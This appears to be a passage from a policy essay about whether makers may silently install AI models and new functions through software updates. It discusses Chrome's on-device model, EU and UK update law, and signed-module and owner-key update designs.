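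The switch weakens Hanff's original claim that home users had no practical way to make the deletion last. But Android Authority found that not everyone had the switch yet. It was also on by default, and someone who has never heard of the model has no reason to look for it. Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that the switch appeared only after Chrome had stored the model. The records in his first article show that one setting controlled both the download and the new settings page. This is good evidence that users could not refuse the model before it was downloaded, though it doesn't establish whether the download or the settings page came first.

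Google later improved its explanation. By August, according to *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* (Mehrotra, 2026), its help page stated that Chrome needs 20 GB of free disk space before it downloads the model, that the switch is the only supported control, and that deleting the files does not prevent another download. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger* describes code suggesting that Chrome might wait for signs of heavy use before downloading the model. That would spare many people an unwanted file, but using a browser frequently does not mean consenting to the download.

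#### Does European law require consent?

Hanff's main legal argument rests on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It requires anyone who stores or reads information on a user's device to get the user's consent first. One exception covers storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A model file is stored information, Chrome did not ask for consent, and Hanff argues that Chrome works without the model.

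The argument seems strong on that last point. Chrome ran on the two Engadget computers that did not have the file, and Google designed Chrome to delete the model when disk space runs short. Google could answer that people who install a browser expect it to protect them from scams, but it would still have to show that this protection strictly requires a 4 GB language model.

An option to opt out does not count as consent either. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to cookies, whether or not the stored information is personal data.

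Hanff's reading could cover far more than AI models, since an automatic security patch also stores information on a device without asking. In 2021, EU governments drafted a replacement for the directive that exempted security updates, provided that the maker told users about each one, let them postpone it and left their privacy settings alone. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so the old rule remains without that exemption. A regulator would probably accept that a patch is necessary for a browser people have chosen to use, but that argument would be harder to make for a writing assistant they have never opened.

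#### What the notice tells people

Chrome 147 described the on-device models as running "without sending your data to Google servers". Chrome 148 dropped those words, as heise's *Chrome* confirmed. Hanff offers three possible explanations on That Privacy Guy: the promise was false, Google is about to break it, or Google's lawyers did not want to defend it.

Another, more innocent possibility is that the old sentence was true of the model but too broad as a promise about everything that uses it. Websites can use the model and send its answers to their own servers, and Google runs many websites. Without an explanation from Google, users can't tell which possibility is right.

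Chrome's interface makes it even harder to know where data goes. Hanff points out that the "AI Mode" button in the address bar sends queries to Google's servers, not the local model. A user who has read about the 4 GB download could easily assume that the button uses the local model.

An added model can also make a device easier to identify. Whether a computer has the model depends partly on its hardware, so a website that checks for it gains another detail to distinguish that computer from others, a technique called fingerprinting. Hanff (2026) reported in October that around 30 of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI interface for fingerprinting, Google advertising or both, without consent. The post does not present the evidence, so other researchers would need to repeat the survey before anyone relies on the figure.

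#### No ruling on Chrome

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on the Chrome download or announced an investigation into it. The nearest decision concerns Android phones. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains measures of 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of the largest technology companies. By August 2027, Google must give competing AI services the same access that its own services have to the models already on Android phones. Competitors must also be able to install their own models on equal terms.

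The Commission's summary does not mention a right to remove Google's models. A month earlier, the Free Software Foundation Europe had demanded in *DMA* (2026) that people be able to remove AI components completely and that Google not reinstall, reactivate or update them without explicit consent.

The Digital Markets Act already gives people a right to uninstall applications, unless an application is essential to the device and other companies could not supply it separately. That exception looks hard to apply to a model, since the July decision requires Google to let competitors supply their own. But the decision also describes Google's models as part of the operating system, which could help Google argue that a model is not an application.

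### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for almost every product that contains software and connects to a device or network. It gives widespread flaws and the "insufficient and inconsistent provision of security updates" as a main reason for regulating. Its rules on updates are in an annex:

- Makers must ensure that security updates can fix vulnerabilities. Where applicable, devices install these updates automatically by default.
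- Users must have a clear and easy way to opt out, notice of available updates and the option to postpone them temporarily.
- Makers must provide security updates separately from updates that change functions, where this is technically feasible.

According to the act, the last rule exists so that people do not have to install new functions just to stay secure. The act does not require automatic updates for products whose users would not expect them, such as factory equipment that an update could interrupt.

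Under the act as adopted, these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026. A product that reaches the market before December 2027 has to meet the update requirements only if the maker substantially modifies it after that date. A software update can count as such a modification if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee. An update that turned an older parcel camera into a face-recognition camera might therefore bring the camera under the new law.

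The act does not give owners a general right to refuse new functions. It requires makers to separate the two kinds of update, but not to ask before installing a functional one. It also would not have stopped Amazon's change to the Echo. The act covers servers that a product needs for its functions, so the maker must secure them but can still choose to process data there.

Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, comes closer to protecting the owner's choice. A company must give consumers advance notice of a change that makes a digital service noticeably worse for them, and they can usually end the contract free of charge. But the directive excludes software sold as part of a physical product, so it offers little help to the owner of a camera or a speaker.

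The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover cars. For new cars, the EU applies UN Regulation No. 156, which requires the manufacturer to tell the user about an update before installing it, including its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions. A similar notice for a doorbell camera would be short enough to show on a phone.

### A security fix that changes behaviour

Changes to ordinary software are often easy to split into separate updates. For example, a programmer can fix the code that reads network messages in one update and add a new menu in another. Changes to a model are much harder to split because retraining can change every weight.

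Suppose a doorbell camera fails to notice anyone who wears a certain printed pattern. The maker retrains the model on pictures that include the pattern. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People missed in 1,000 photos with the pattern | 900 | 80 |
| Correct answers on 10,000 ordinary photos | 9,700 | 9,600 |
| Old mistakes that the new model corrects | – | 250 |
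| New mistakes | – | 350 |

The camera's new model fixes a security flaw. On ordinary photos, its accuracy is only one percentage point lower, but its answer differs from the old model's in 600 cases out of 10,000. Some owners will start getting alerts about a tree the camera used to ignore, and others will stop getting alerts about visitors it used to detect. The maker can't send the security fix separately because no subset of the changed weights contains only that fix.

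The maker could leave the old model alone and add a small second model that looks for the pattern. DeepPayload used the same structure for an attack. The fix would then be separate, but it would take extra memory, and an attacker might get around it with a slightly different pattern. The maker could also train the new model to copy the old one's answers on ordinary photos, which should reduce the changes but not eliminate them.

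The legal text was written for software in general and has no test for models, so it is unclear whether a second model would make separation "technically feasible" in the legal sense. Under a sensible reading, the maker could release the retrained model as a security update if it reported how the model's behaviour had changed and added no new abilities. If the maker also wants the camera to recognise faces, it can train the fix without that ability and release face recognition later.

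Chrome's design allows such a division in only one direction. Some of its functions, such as proofreading, use a small set of additional weights, called LoRA weights, that adapt the shared model to one task. Google can add a function by sending these weights without changing the shared model. But a new version of the shared model always needs new LoRA weights, so a security fix to that model can affect every function that depends on it.

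Chrome's off switch has the same problem because scam detection and writing help share one model. Someone who removes the model to avoid writing help also loses scam detection. The Cyber Resilience Act treats browsers as important for security, so Google may have to decide before the end of 2027 which of its model updates are security updates.

### The British approach

The UK's product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, are much narrower. Makers of connected consumer products may not use default passwords that are easy to guess or shared across products. They must also explain how to report a security flaw and publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

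The rules do not require updates to be automatic or separate from new functions, and a maker can comply by publishing a short support period. The published period helps buyers compare cameras, but it does not help an owner who receives an unwanted machine-learning model two years later. The rules cover phones but exclude most laptops and desktop computers, so they don't address the Chrome dispute.

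### Ask first or install silently?

The strongest evidence for silent updates comes from browsers. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei used Google's server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new versions. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome's active users had the newest version, compared with 85% for Firefox and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated silently, Firefox asked users to confirm, and Opera required a full reinstallation.

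Duebendorfer worked at Google, and the figures are old, but they suggest that most of the difference between Chrome and Opera came from the effort an update took. Asking users a simple question lowered Firefox's share of up-to-date users by about 12 percentage points compared with Chrome, though some of that gap may have had other causes. In a fleet of a million devices, a 12-point gap would leave 120,000 more devices with a known flaw. A router or camera may do worse than Firefox because it often has no screen for a prompt, and its owner may not check the companion app for months.

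Owners who don't update can also harm other people. An attacker can use a vulnerable router to intercept a whole household's updates, or a hijacked car to carry someone else's traffic. This is a good reason to install security fixes by default, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

Protecting other people is a much weaker reason to add functions without asking than to install security fixes without asking, because nobody else becomes less safe if an owner declines a writing assistant. *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* (Hamilton, 2026) argues that years of silent updates have made opting out seem normal. Browser makers gained acceptance for silent updates largely by using them to fix flaws. A maker that also uses them for its own product plans gives people a reason to switch updates off, and those who do lose the fixes as well.

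Hanff suggests asking for consent when someone first uses a feature. When a user first clicks "Help me write", Chrome could explain that the feature needs a 4 GB file and ask whether to download it. This works well for writing help, because users are asked when they have a reason to care. It doesn't work for scam detection, because people don't know in advance which page will try to cheat them. Chrome would have to ask about scam detection during setup, or turn it on by default and tell users.

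The FSFE's demand goes too far in one respect. If Google needed explicit consent for every update to an AI component, a phone whose owner ignored the question would keep a model with a known weakness. Google could instead ask for consent before installing a component or changing its use, and then apply security fixes automatically. This would respect the owner's choice and leave far fewer phones with known weaknesses. The maker would still decide what counts as a security fix, so outsiders need to be able to check. A public log of model releases, with the stated purpose of each, would make it easier to catch a maker that hides new functions among its fixes.

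### Owners who want different software

Some owners want to replace the maker's software altogether. They may want a camera that never contacts a server, or a speaker that still works after its maker goes out of business. A device that accepts only software signed by its maker blocks these owners as effectively as it blocks attackers.

Owners need more control over updates once official support ends. The Cyber Resilience Act generally requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. A sensor that stays on a wall for 12 years could therefore go seven years without fixes. If the device accepts only the manufacturer's software, its owner can only disconnect it, replace it or accept the risk.

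Makers have some good reasons for the restriction. For example, modified software could make a radio transmitter exceed legal power limits. In 2016, the router maker TP-Link paid $200,000 in a settlement with the American regulator, the FCC, because some of its products could transmit above the permitted power. TP-Link also agreed to work on letting customers install other companies' firmware. The FCC evidently thought that a maker could protect the radio settings without locking the whole router.

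Customisation creates weaknesses. Chen and colleagues classified the update-related vulnerabilities that researchers and companies disclosed from 2020 to 2024, and traced more than half to features for customising devices. They also found five new vulnerabilities. They counted flaws rather than attacks. One popular camera let owners add their own scripts but checked the script file less strictly than the main firmware, so an attacker could hide a command in the file's name. The maker could have prevented this by checking the scripts properly, while still letting owners add them.

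#### A signed menu of modules

The same researchers propose IMUP, a system that lets owners accept some parts of an update and decline others. For example, a camera's owner could accept motion detection but decline cloud-based recognition.

An ordinary signature covers one exact image, so every combination of modules would need its own. With 20 optional modules, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. IMUP instead uses a chameleon hash, a kind of hash that stays the same when someone with a secret changes the contents. A toy version works like this:

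hash = 2ᵐ × 8ʳ

Let m be a number that represents the module, and r a helper value sent with it. If m is 4 and r is 5, the hash is 2⁴ × 8⁵, which equals 2¹⁹. The secret is that 8 equals 2³. Anyone who knows this can replace the module with one numbered 7 and lower r to 4 without changing the hash. The secret is obvious in this example, but real versions use remainders of very large numbers, which make it infeasible to find.

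The maker's server does the heavy calculation and reuses combinations it has built before. The device only checks the result. In a test with 30,000 customised requests, the server produced updates 2.9 times as fast as a system that installs software package by package, and devices were out of service for about a sixth as long.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker who obtained 95% of the secret keys would need over 300 times as much computing as the real server to forge an image. If the server needed one minute for an image, an attacker with similar hardware would need about five hours. That would be a serious obstacle to someone with a laptop, but it is a small margin by the standards of cryptography, where forging a signature without the key should be infeasible.

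IMUP would help people who object to an added model if the maker offers it as a separate module. The maker still decides which modules exist, so IMUP would not help an owner who wants software from someone else. It also cannot separate a fix from a change in behaviour within a retrained model.

#### A key for the owner

A maker can instead let the owner add a signing key, as some Android phones already do. The owner unlocks the bootloader, which erases the phone's data so that a thief can't use the feature to read it, and then installs their own key. After that, the phone accepts software signed with that key and shows a warning at start-up.

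On a small device, the maker could require the owner to hold down a button while adding the key, which would prevent remote attackers from adding their own. A public key is small enough to fit in such a device's memory. The device would also need a way to restore the original software, because an owner can't easily tell whether a previous owner or an abusive partner has installed something else.

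SUIT can limit what each key may change, so a camera could accept the owner's key for the model and the application but only the maker's key for the radio software. The owner could then install a model that detects parcels and ignores faces, while the transmitter stayed within its legal limits. The maker would no longer decide what the camera detects, which may be why it would resist the idea even where the engineering is simple.
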